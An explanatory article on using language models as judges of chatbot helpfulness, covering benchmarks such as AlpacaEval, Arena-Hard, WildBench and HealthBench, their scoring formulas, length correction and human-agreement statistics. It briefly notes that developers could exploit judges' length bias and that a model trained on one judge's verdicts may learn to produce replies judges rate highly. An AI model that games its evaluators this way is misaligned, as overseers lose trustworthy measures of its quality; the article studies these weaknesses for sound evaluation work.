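# Language models as judges of helpfulness: what single-turn scores measure and what they miss in interactive use

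## How does a language model score the helpfulness of a single reply?

A large language model is a computer program that continues or answers text, and a chat model is one trained to respond to people's requests. To find out how useful a chat model is, developers commonly give it a prompt, then pass the prompt and the model's one reply to a second language model, the judge, which returns a score. This practice, called "LLM-as-a-judge", took its present form in 2023. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call it the dominant way of evaluating language models and point to hundreds of documented deployments in production systems.

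Developers want to measure utility, meaning how well a reply or a whole conversation serves what the user is trying to do. "Helpfulness" usually means utility as scored by a judge, which can differ from the actual utility. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. Single-turn evaluation gives a model one prompt and scores its reply. Multi-turn evaluation covers several turns in which later messages depend on earlier ones, as when a user asks for a recipe, then mentions a nut allergy, then asks for the quantities for six people.

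### From word overlap to judges

Older automatic scores, such as BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarization, count the words and short word sequences that a model's output shares with a reference text. This works tolerably well when good outputs resemble each other, but it fails for a request such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, where two excellent posts may share few phrases and nobody has written a reference. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave this limitation as a reason to try language models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

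Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of references but miss much of what chat training changes. LLaMA-13B, a model without such training, scored 47.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Alpaca-13B, the same model after training on instructions, scored 48.1. When GPT-4 graded their open-ended replies out of ten, LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 and Alpaca-13B averaged 4.53.

Those grades came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and math. Each question has one follow-up, so the benchmark that made language-model judges popular tested two-turn conversations. GPT-4's choices matched those of human experts about as often as the experts' matched each other, which did much to win acceptance for the method. MT-Bench is now mostly of historical interest because current models score too close to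 the top. Zheng and colleagues also noted that a single score mixes accuracy, relevance and creativity, and largely leaves out safety. Both limits still apply to most helpfulness scores.

Public leaderboards use helpfulness scores to rank models, and developers can use them to choose between versions of a model, including checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in one training run. Some studies compare a helpfulness score with a safety score, because a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. For example, *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses a judge's score for the quality of health advice in work on training medical models without making them less safe.

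A judge's verdicts can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that earn a reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a small Llama model (8 billion parameters), trained on the verdicts of a judge built on Qwen3-8B, ranked second on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark with a score of 90.8%. But a model trained on one judge's verdicts may have learned to produce replies that judges in general rate highly, which would make the benchmark's judge a poor independent check.

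### The procedure

The kind of usefulness a score can reflect depends on the prompts. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has 805 instructions meant to represent what people typed into the public demo of an early chat model. More than half are requests for information. Arena-Hard began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put one question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English, then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. They used GPT-4 Turbo to count how many of seven qualities, such as complexity, domain knowledge and specificity, each prompt had. They dropped prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics averaging below five, then took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics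 to make the final set of 500.

The filter selects for specific prompts, which ask for a well-defined output and leave no ambiguity. As a side effect, it tends to remove the vague or half-finished requests that people often send. More than half of the remaining prompts concern coding and debugging.

**Generating replies.** The tested model answers every prompt, usually once. If the judge will compare replies, a fixed reference model, called the baseline, answers the same prompts in advance. Settings such as a hidden instruction to be brief or thorough change the replies and can change the score a good deal.

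The judge is typically an ordinary chat model with a prompt that tells it how to score a reply. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) divides such a prompt into a description of the task, the request with its reply, a rubric (a written list of criteria for checking the reply) and sometimes a reference answer. In the paper's own template, the rubric describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. The judge must first write feedback, then give a whole-number score, and add nothing else.

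The way a rubric is written can affect the score. When the same researchers listed the rubric's five levels from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5, GPT-4o changed its score for 23.6% of the replies in one test set.

Prompts also differ in how much work the judge must do before giving a verdict. *JudgeBench* (2024) contrasts a plain prompt, which asks only for the preferred reply, with Arena-Hard's, which has the judge write its own answer to the request and analyze both replies before deciding. The second takes more computation and seems to help when there is a right answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of replies to ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of the 20 cases with the default prompt and in 6 when it had to solve the problem first. The count fell to 3 when the judge produced its solution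 in a separate step and the prompt included that solution as a reference. This is a large drop, though in a small sample.

In pairwise judging, the judge receives two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. In pointwise judging, it receives one reply and gives it a score. Pairwise judging is better at detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly if every model is compared with every other. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so most pairwise benchmarks compare each model only with the baseline. Pointwise judging needs just one judgment per reply, but absolute scores tend to drift when the judge model changes.

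Judges show position bias, a tendency to favor a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of very similar replies from GPT-3.5, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of the pairs. The cautious remedy is to run each comparison twice, with the replies in opposite positions, and count a win only if the same reply wins both times. Anything else is a tie. Another remedy, which requires only one run per comparison, is to choose the order at random for each prompt. This removes the systematic advantage from the average over many prompts, but any single verdict may still be wrong.

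**Aggregating.** The last step turns hundreds of verdicts into one number. For pointwise scores it is usually a mean. For pairwise verdicts it is usually the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the tested model's reply to the baseline's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

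Here *m* is the tested model, *b* the baseline and *x* a prompt. The models' replies to *x* are *z_m* and *z_b*. The function *f* is the judge's preference for the tested model's reply, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, or a value in between if the judge outputs a probability. Benchmarks that allow ties commonly count them as 0.5. 𝔼 is the average over prompts. A model compared with itself scores 50, and swapping the two models changes a win rate of 70 to 30.

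### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose the prompt asks for a two-sentence message telling a team that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday at 10. The tested model's reply and the baseline's reply both meet the request and give the new day and time. The tested model's reply also asks anyone who cannot come to say so, while the baseline's apologizes for the short notice.

In the first run, the tested model's reply comes first, and the judge rates it slightly better because it invites people to report a clash. In the second run, the baseline's reply comes first, and the judge rates that one slightly better because its apology is courteous. Each reply won only when it was placed first, so the cautious rule counts the comparison as a tie and *f* is 0.5.

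Suppose the benchmark has three more prompts, and the tested model wins two of them in both orders and loses the third in both orders. Its win rate is 100 × (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 62.5. If the developers had run only the first order, the meeting prompt would have counted as a win and the win rate would have been 75. On a benchmark of several hundred prompts, one such verdict barely changes the score, but a judge that often favors the first position would shift it much more.

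There are gentler ways to handle a narrow verdict than calling it a tie. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, a software package that runs several judge benchmarks through one interface, have the judge give each reply a score from 0 to 10 and convert the difference into a probability:

$$P(\text{B preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3\,(s_B - s_A)}}$$

Scores of 10 and 9 give the higher-scoring reply a probability of about 0.57, and scores of 10 and 1 give it about 0.94. Equal scores give exactly 0.5. A near-tie therefore changes the total very little, whichever reply scores higher.

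### AlpacaEval and the correction for length

AlpacaEval's judge receives one prompt and two replies in random order. It answers with a single letter that stands for one of the replies, and the evaluation code takes the probability, *f*, that the judge model assigned to each letter. In the standard setup of AlpacaEval's second version, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the source of the baseline replies.

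The designers at first left length alone, because human raters in their data also leaned toward longer replies. Once AlpacaEval had become a public leaderboard, developers could exploit this: asking the baseline model itself for more detail lifted its win rate from 50.0 to 64.3. Dubois and colleagues responded with a statistical correction. They fit a model that predicts the judge's preferences from several influences, one of them length, and then compute what it predicts when the two replies are equally long. The prediction is

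$$q = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where *q* is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model's reply. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), turns any number *u* into a probability, and turns zero into 0.5. Inside the brackets stand three terms:

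- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the general advantage of the tested model over the baseline, whatever the prompt and the length.
- The length term starts from the difference in length between the two replies. Dividing by the standard deviation of that difference puts it on a common scale, and the tanh function flattens it toward −1 or 1, so that a reply five times too long gains little more than one three times too long. The coefficient φ expresses how strongly length sways the verdicts for this pair of models.
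- The instruction term allows for the fact that some prompts are harder for the baseline than others. The difficulty of prompt *x* is γ_x, and the ψ coefficients express how each model's results move with it.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues delete the length term and average over the prompts:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(M+I_x)}}$$

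where *N* is the number of prompts, *M* the model term and *I_x* the instruction term for prompt *x*.

In an invented example, the model term is −0.2, the instruction term is 0.1, φ is 0.8, and the reply is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, which brings the sum to 0.51 and the predicted preference to 62%. Removing the length term lowers the sum to −0.1 and the predicted preference to 48%, changing an apparent win into a narrow loss.

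Real corrections for length can be just as large. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote replies little more than half as long as the baseline's. Length control raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved the model up 20 places in the ranking.

Adding a model to the leaderboard does not change older scores, because one joint fit over many models sets the difficulty values γ_x, and a separate fit for each model then sets the other coefficients. A weak penalty also keeps φ small. Without it, a developer could truncate the replies on which a model does badly, and the regression would attribute the failures to length and restore the lost credit.

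The length correction treats the whole effect of length as unwanted, although a reply may be longer because it contains a step the user needs. It also doesn't fully prevent manipulation. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% as its developers changed the length they asked for.

### Arena-Hard, WildBench and HealthBench

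Arena-Hard uses a finer scale than AlpacaEval. After writing its own answer, the judge rates the two replies on a five-step scale from strongly favoring one to strongly favoring the other, so a heavy defeat counts more than a slight one. The judge sees every pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments for 500 prompts and cost about $20 per model in 2024. A Bradley–Terry model then gives each chat model a strength β, chosen so that the probability of model A beating model B, logistic(β_A − β_B), fits the verdicts as well as possible. These strengths determine each model's win rate against the baseline. To show the uncertainty in that rate, Li and colleagues use bootstrapping, which means they resample the verdicts many times and report the range of the recomputed win rates. An optional style control adds terms for length, headers, bold type and lists, much as AlpacaEval's regression does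 for length alone.

For *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) selected 1,024 tasks from a million conversations between people and chatbots, aiming to match the mix of tasks that real users bring. They left out tasks that three models all rated easy. The judge receives the conversation so far, with up to four earlier turns, and a checklist of five to ten questions specific to the task. For an essay on the G20 summit, the questions include whether the text exceeds 1,200 words and whether it refers to ancient Indian history, both of which the user had requested. Two language models drafted the checklists and people reviewed them.

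WildBench computes two scores, WB-Reward and WB-Score. WB-Reward compares a reply with a baseline model's reply. A reply earns 1 if it is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. The results are averaged over three baselines of different strength, so that the score depends less on the quirks of any one of them. To limit length bias, WildBench counts a slight win by either reply as a tie if the winner is longer by more than a set number of characters. For WB-Score, the judge grades each reply on its own from 1 to 10, and WildBench subtracts 5 and doubles the result. A barely acceptable reply therefore scores 0, an 8 becomes 6, and a model's overall score can be negative.

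HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, does without a baseline and without any overall impression of quality. It has 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply to each should and should not contain, some 48,000 in all according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. As *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes the procedure, the judge, GPT-4.1, receives the conversation with the reply and a single criterion, and returns only whether the reply meets it. A new request follows for the next criterion. The score for conversation *i* is

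$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

where *w_ij* is the point value of criterion *j*, and *z_ij* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. The denominator contains positive points only, so a perfect reply scores 1.

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) test their own company's medical assistant. In one example, a clinician describes a hemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps falling. A reply earns 10 points for saying in its first sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor, and it loses 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never told the clinician to call anyone. It scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

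Implementations handle that negative value differently. Ravichandran and colleagues print code that raises any negative score to 0 before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* keeps negative scores and limits only the final mean to the range from 0 to 1. If the assistant's next reply were perfect, the average would be 0.50 with the first method and 0.44 with the second. Health scores from two papers may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

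| Benchmark | What the judge receives | Verdict | Number that comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | One prompt and two replies in random order | Probability that the tested model's reply is better | Win rate from 0 to 100, corrected for length |
| Arena-Hard | One prompt and two replies, in both orders | Five-step preference, after the judge's own answer | Win rate against the baseline, with an uncertainty range |
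| WildBench | Up to four earlier turns, the last message, a checklist, and one or two replies | Five-step preference, or a grade from 1 to 10 | WB-Reward from −1 to 1; WB-Score from −8 to 10 |
| HealthBench | A conversation, one reply and one criterion at a time | Met or not met | Share of the available points, from 0 to 1 |

WildBench and HealthBench both contain conversations of several turns, but the judge scores only the tested model's reply to the last user message. The earlier messages are a fixed history, written beforehand, and are effectively a long prompt for the tested model. In MT-Bench, the second question follows the tested model's own first answer, as in a live conversation. A fixed history gives all models identical input, but it also excludes any mistakes a model would have made in earlier turns.

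### Judges and benchmarks in 2026

Most of these benchmarks are still in use, with newer judges. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) reports length-controlled AlpacaEval scores with GPT-4.1 as judge, the setup that the Allen Institute for AI used for its open model Olmo 3. Olmo 3.1 32B scored 60.1, GPT-5.2 83.5 and GPT-5 Chat 88.5. The baseline is still GPT-4 Turbo from 2023, which leaves little room for strong models to score higher. Arena-Hard's second version has 500 hard prompts, with o3-mini as the baseline, and 250 creative-writing prompts, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline. The judge is GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports scores on this version and on WildBench for a set of small models trained by AI agents. On WildBench, which it reports on a wider scale, the untrained starting model scored −63.1.

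The same model's win rate falls when it is compared with a stronger baseline. Using the same judge for both versions of Arena-Hard, Lushtaku and colleagues found that the open model Qwen3.5-9B won 81% of comparisons on the first version and 50% on the second. A win rate means little unless the report names the benchmark version, the baseline and the judge.

For health, OpenAI moved in 2026 to HealthBench Professional, which is built around clinicians' work and uses GPT-5.4 as the judge. The benchmark deducts points for long replies, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that it does so before averaging the scores. OpenAI made the test, the judge and the top-scoring system. Its figures, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, are 59.0 for GPT-5.4 inside its product for clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone, 47.0 for Claude Opus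 4.7 and 43.7 for replies that physicians wrote.

Language models now judge finished work as well as chat replies. *RRSI* (2026) uses a panel of three judge models on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The panel chooses between an AI system's deliverable and a human expert's, and the paper reports the win rate over 185 tasks. For another benchmark, APEX-Agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash checks the work against a rubric for each task.

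Language model judgments are now cheap enough that cost is rarely the deciding factor. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues compared in April 2026 cost between $0.15 and $5.00 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Lushtaku and colleagues paid about 25 cents per thousand judgments with Gemma 4 31B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They also favor judges with downloadable weights because a company can alter or withdraw a model that it offers only as a service, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4o, and nobody can then repeat the scores that depended on it.

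## How closely do judges agree with people, and what does agreement prove?

The case for language-model judges rests largely on one result from 2023. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared six chat models' replies to MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 picked the same reply as a human rater in 85% of comparisons. Two human raters picked the same reply in 81% of first-turn comparisons and 82% of second-turn ones.

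These percentages leave out ties, which made up 36% of first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. Ties included cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the replies was switched. With ties counted, GPT-4 matched people 66% of the time, and people matched each other 63% of the time on the first turn and 67% on the second. Random choice among three options would give 33%. GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but the famous figure of over 80% applies only when both raters chose a winner.

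Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better than they are. Without ties, GPT-3.5 agreed with Chatbot Arena voters 83% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 87% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 54% and 64%, and the gap widened because GPT-3.5 reached a consistent verdict less often.

Agreement also depends on how far apart the compared models are in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that it rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Their six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, so many of the choices were easy. A developer who compares two versions of the same model should expect agreement nearer 70%.

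An agreement rate shows only how closely a judge's verdicts match people's. It does not show whether the judge is reliable, meaning that it would give the same verdict if asked again. It also does not show whether the people's labels were a sound target, which affects validity, or whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure, in this case utility.

### Cohen's kappa and the gap on MT-Bench

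In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran the largest test of judges so far. They tested 21 judge models from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with expert votes. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs in which one reply is correct and the other wrong. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs in which one reply is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

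Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are, because two raters who guess will sometimes agree. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products gives *p_e*. If both raters choose the first reply half the time and the second reply the other half, *p_e* is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

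On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.511, and its raw agreement with the human labels was 84.9%. For all 21 judges, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement.

Chance cannot explain a gap of that size. With balanced two-way labels, 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of (0.849 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.70. With balanced three-way labels, chance agreement falls to a third and kappa rises to 0.77. Solving the formula for *p_e* shows what the published pair of numbers would require:

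$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.849 - 0.511}{1 - 0.511} \approx 0.69$$

Two raters would agree by chance 69% of the time on a two-way choice only if both favored the same position in about 81% of comparisons. Nothing suggests the MT-Bench labels are that lopsided, and Norman and colleagues themselves describe them as balanced.

Ties are the likely explanation. Norman and colleagues compute raw agreement only over comparisons in which the human rater chose a winner. They don't mention this restriction for kappa, and when they discuss kappa they treat MT-Bench as having three labels (first reply, second reply and tie).

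Suppose, for example, that people label 1,000 comparisons, 400 for the first reply, 400 for the second and 200 as ties. A judge that never declares a tie picks each position half the time and agrees with people on 680 of the 800 comparisons that have a winner. Excluding ties, its raw agreement is 85% and its kappa is 0.70. Over all 1,000 comparisons, its raw agreement is 68%. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.40, so kappa is 0.28 / 0.60, or 0.47. Several judges in the study have almost exactly this combination of raw agreement without ties and kappa with ties. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, has 84.1% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.465.

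For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correction for chance accounts for about 15 points of the 34-point gap, and the different treatment of ties could account for the other 19. The RewardBench results support this explanation because that benchmark has no ties. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94.0% of the RewardBench labels, which should give a kappa of 0.880 on a balanced two-way choice, and the published value is 0.879.

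A kappa of 0.511 is about as high as human raters reach with each other on this material. Zheng and colleagues found that human raters agreed 63% and 67% of the time with ties counted, which corresponds to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.51 if chance agreement is a third. GPT-4's 66% agreement corresponds to 0.49. The best judge of 2026 therefore agrees with a human rater about as well as another human rater does, much as GPT-4 did in 2023.

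Disagreement between raters also limits how high any judge can score. Suppose each rater independently sides with the majority view with probability *q*. Two raters then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 81% when *q* is about 0.89. A judge that always chose the majority view would therefore agree with an individual rater in only about 89% of comparisons, or fewer if some comparisons are more contentious than others. The 21 judges scored between 78.8% and 85.1%, so there is little room to distinguish them on MT-Bench.

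### Judges that rank differently on different benchmarks

Kappas range only from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, but from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Eleven of the 21 judges also moved at least four places in the ranking between one benchmark and another. The table shows six of them, with their ranks in brackets.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench |
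|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 0.451 (9) | 0.487 (14) | 0.809 (14) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

Some of this movement is noise. Neighboring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, and sampling 2,391 comparisons alone gives a standard error of about 0.014. But noise cannot explain why Llama 3.3 70B, slightly ahead of MiniMax M2.7 on MT-Bench, is so far behind it on JudgeBench. MT-Bench tests whether a judge can predict which reply a person will like, while JudgeBench tests whether it can work out which reply is right.

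*JudgeBench* consists of 350 pairs of answers by GPT-4o, one correct and one incorrect, to hard questions whose answers a program can check. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and researchers kept only the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Because the same model wrote both answers, they look alike, and style gives a judge little help. The pairs cover college-level knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42).

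In the original test, the judge saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as errors. GPT-4o got 50.9% right with a plain prompt and 56.6% with Arena-Hard's prompt. *JudgeBench* describes this as barely better than guessing, which is slightly unfair, because random guessing would score 50% only if the judge picked the same response in both orders, and 25% if it guessed afresh each time. Norman and colleagues used a more lenient method, scoring one verdict per pair, and GPT-4o got 66.7% right.

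Newer judges have largely overcome the difficulty. In the 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 95.6% of the pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96.4%. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, so these judges might do even better in ordinary use. In the original test, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 80.9% at its highest.

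Models have trouble judging tasks that they can't do themselves. *JudgeBench* also tested models on answering the questions directly. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two rates differed more within individual subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at doing it (75.0% against 58.9%), perhaps because a wrong step is easier to spot than to avoid. In coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but picked the working program in only 64.3% of the pairs.

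Models are especially bad at catching their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on pairs of answers written by GPT-4o to 44.8% on pairs it had written itself.

Benchmark developers often keep an old judge so that new scores stay comparable with earlier ones. GPT-4.1, a judge for HealthBench and for recent AlpacaEval results, was wrong on a quarter of the JudgeBench pairs. That error rate is a reason to doubt its choices between two long technical answers from stronger models, but it is little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 can check whether a medical reply mentions an ambulance.

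Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness, and treating kappa as the main result. Their findings directly support using both kinds of benchmark, but kappas from benchmarks with different labels are not comparable. For example, GPT-5.4-mini has nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, but it is not far below the level of human raters on MT-Bench and gets three in ten pairs wrong on JudgeBench.

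### A judge that repeats itself can still be wrong

Reliability is the easiest property to test, because it requires no human labels. Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons three to five times and measured how well each judge agreed with itself. Qwen 3 8B scored highest on MT-Bench, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was also the judge most affected by the order of the replies, and its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289. High reliability doesn't show that a judge is useful, since a judge that always chose the first reply would also agree with itself perfectly.

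Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same contrast with scores from 0 to 100. Nine people and two small judge models rated 300 replies by GPT-2, a very weak model, to questions on facts, mathematics, writing and other subjects. Llama 3 8B gave 97.3% of the replies the same score in all three runs, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On average, Llama 3 8B also scored replies 23 points higher than people did.

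The nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so disagreement among them was not the problem. But both judges are small and old by 2026 standards, and the results do not carry over to the best judges.

Haldar and Hockenmaier report in *Rating Roulette* that judges' scores varied so much between runs that some were almost arbitrary. Much of the difference between their findings and those above probably comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Norman and colleagues used a temperature of 0, and they cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at that setting but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1.

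The same judge model can agree with people more or less depending on its prompt. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, had Qwen 3.5 9B rate the toxicity of a shopping chatbot's replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can give partial credit for near misses on a scale. With a short rubric, alpha was −0.398, because the judge gave nearly everything one of the two lowest scores. With the longer guidelines that the human raters had used, it was 0.757. More detail in the prompt did not consistently improve agreement when the judge rated bias or personalization. A published agreement rate therefore applies only to the judge, prompt and task it was measured with, and a developer who changes any of these has to measure it again.

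### When more than one rating is defensible

Standard tests of a judge combine several people's ratings of each item into one label, which is treated as correct. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object that many items have no single correct label, a problem they call rating indeterminacy. The request may be ambiguous, the criterion may be vague, or informed people may disagree on principle. For example, a careful rater could defend calling a thorough two-page answer to a casual question either helpful or unhelpful.

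Measured agreement between raters can depend on whether they must choose a single answer. In a forced-choice task, a rater must pick one option, such as yes or no. In a response-set task, the rater marks every option that seems reasonable, which may be both. Two raters who each find both yes and no acceptable hold the same view, but they may be recorded as disagreeing if forced to choose. Two raters can also give the same forced answer while holding different views.

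The size of the effect depends on a quantity that Guerdan and colleagues call β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For a yes-or-no question, the share of replies for which yes is acceptable is

$$P(\text{yes acceptable}) = P(\text{chose yes}) + \beta \cdot P(\text{chose no})$$

Suppose people and a judge give identical forced answers on whether each reply is helpful, with 60% yes and 40% no. Let β be the share of forced no answers for which yes would also be acceptable. If β is 0.3 for people and 0 for the judge, people find yes acceptable for 72% of the replies and the judge for only 60%. Their measured agreement is perfect, but they differ by 12 percentage points on how many replies could be called helpful.

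Guerdan and colleagues estimated β for commercial models by asking them both kinds of question. For the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. They then compared two ways of choosing a judge, by its agreement with forced choices or by how well it would do the developer's task, such as estimating what share of replies is acceptable. On the fluency task, one common measure of agreement favored GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

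The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that the standard approach picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets. This worst-case figure depends on an assumed value for the human β. The researchers tried a range of values because they couldn't measure β from the existing datasets, which contained only people's forced choices. The tasks concerned properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, and helpfulness in open-ended chat may be more or less ambiguous.

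The remedies take fairly little effort. A clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option removes much of the ambiguity. When forced choices already existed, collecting both kinds of answer for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in the experiments.

### What the human labels contain

Raters can still disagree when ties are allowed, because some choose a tie more readily than others. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained raters who could choose either reply or remain neutral. Raters who often chose "neutral" when judging helpfulness also tended to choose it when judging harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73, though only ten people did both tasks. Some of the three-way disagreement on MT-Bench may likewise reflect raters' habits more than different opinions of the replies.

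In the same study, He and colleagues gave a judge examples of one rater's earlier choices, and its accuracy in predicting that person's other choices rose by up to 9.9 percentage points. The best setups also included the rater's spoken reasons for those choices. Such examples would help little if disagreement were all random error. People apply different standards, which a consensus label can hide, and a judge that matches the average may not serve any particular user especially well.

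Expertise is another source of difference. *JudgeBench* argues that lay raters can tell whether a reply follows instructions and reads well, but cannot check a difficult proof or program in the time they have, and may instead choose whichever answer looks more plausible or is longer. If so, a judge trained or chosen to match lay raters will have the same weakness. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with graduate students 85% of the time and with the public 87% of the time, but most of the questions did not require specialist knowledge, and the two groups rated different replies.

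Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether some ratings express preferences at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. When asked again months later, they may give an almost unrelated answer. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, and the wording of the question or the order of the options can change it.

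People may also have firm preferences but interpret "helpful" differently. One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Repeating the question would not reveal these differences, since each rater would answer consistently.

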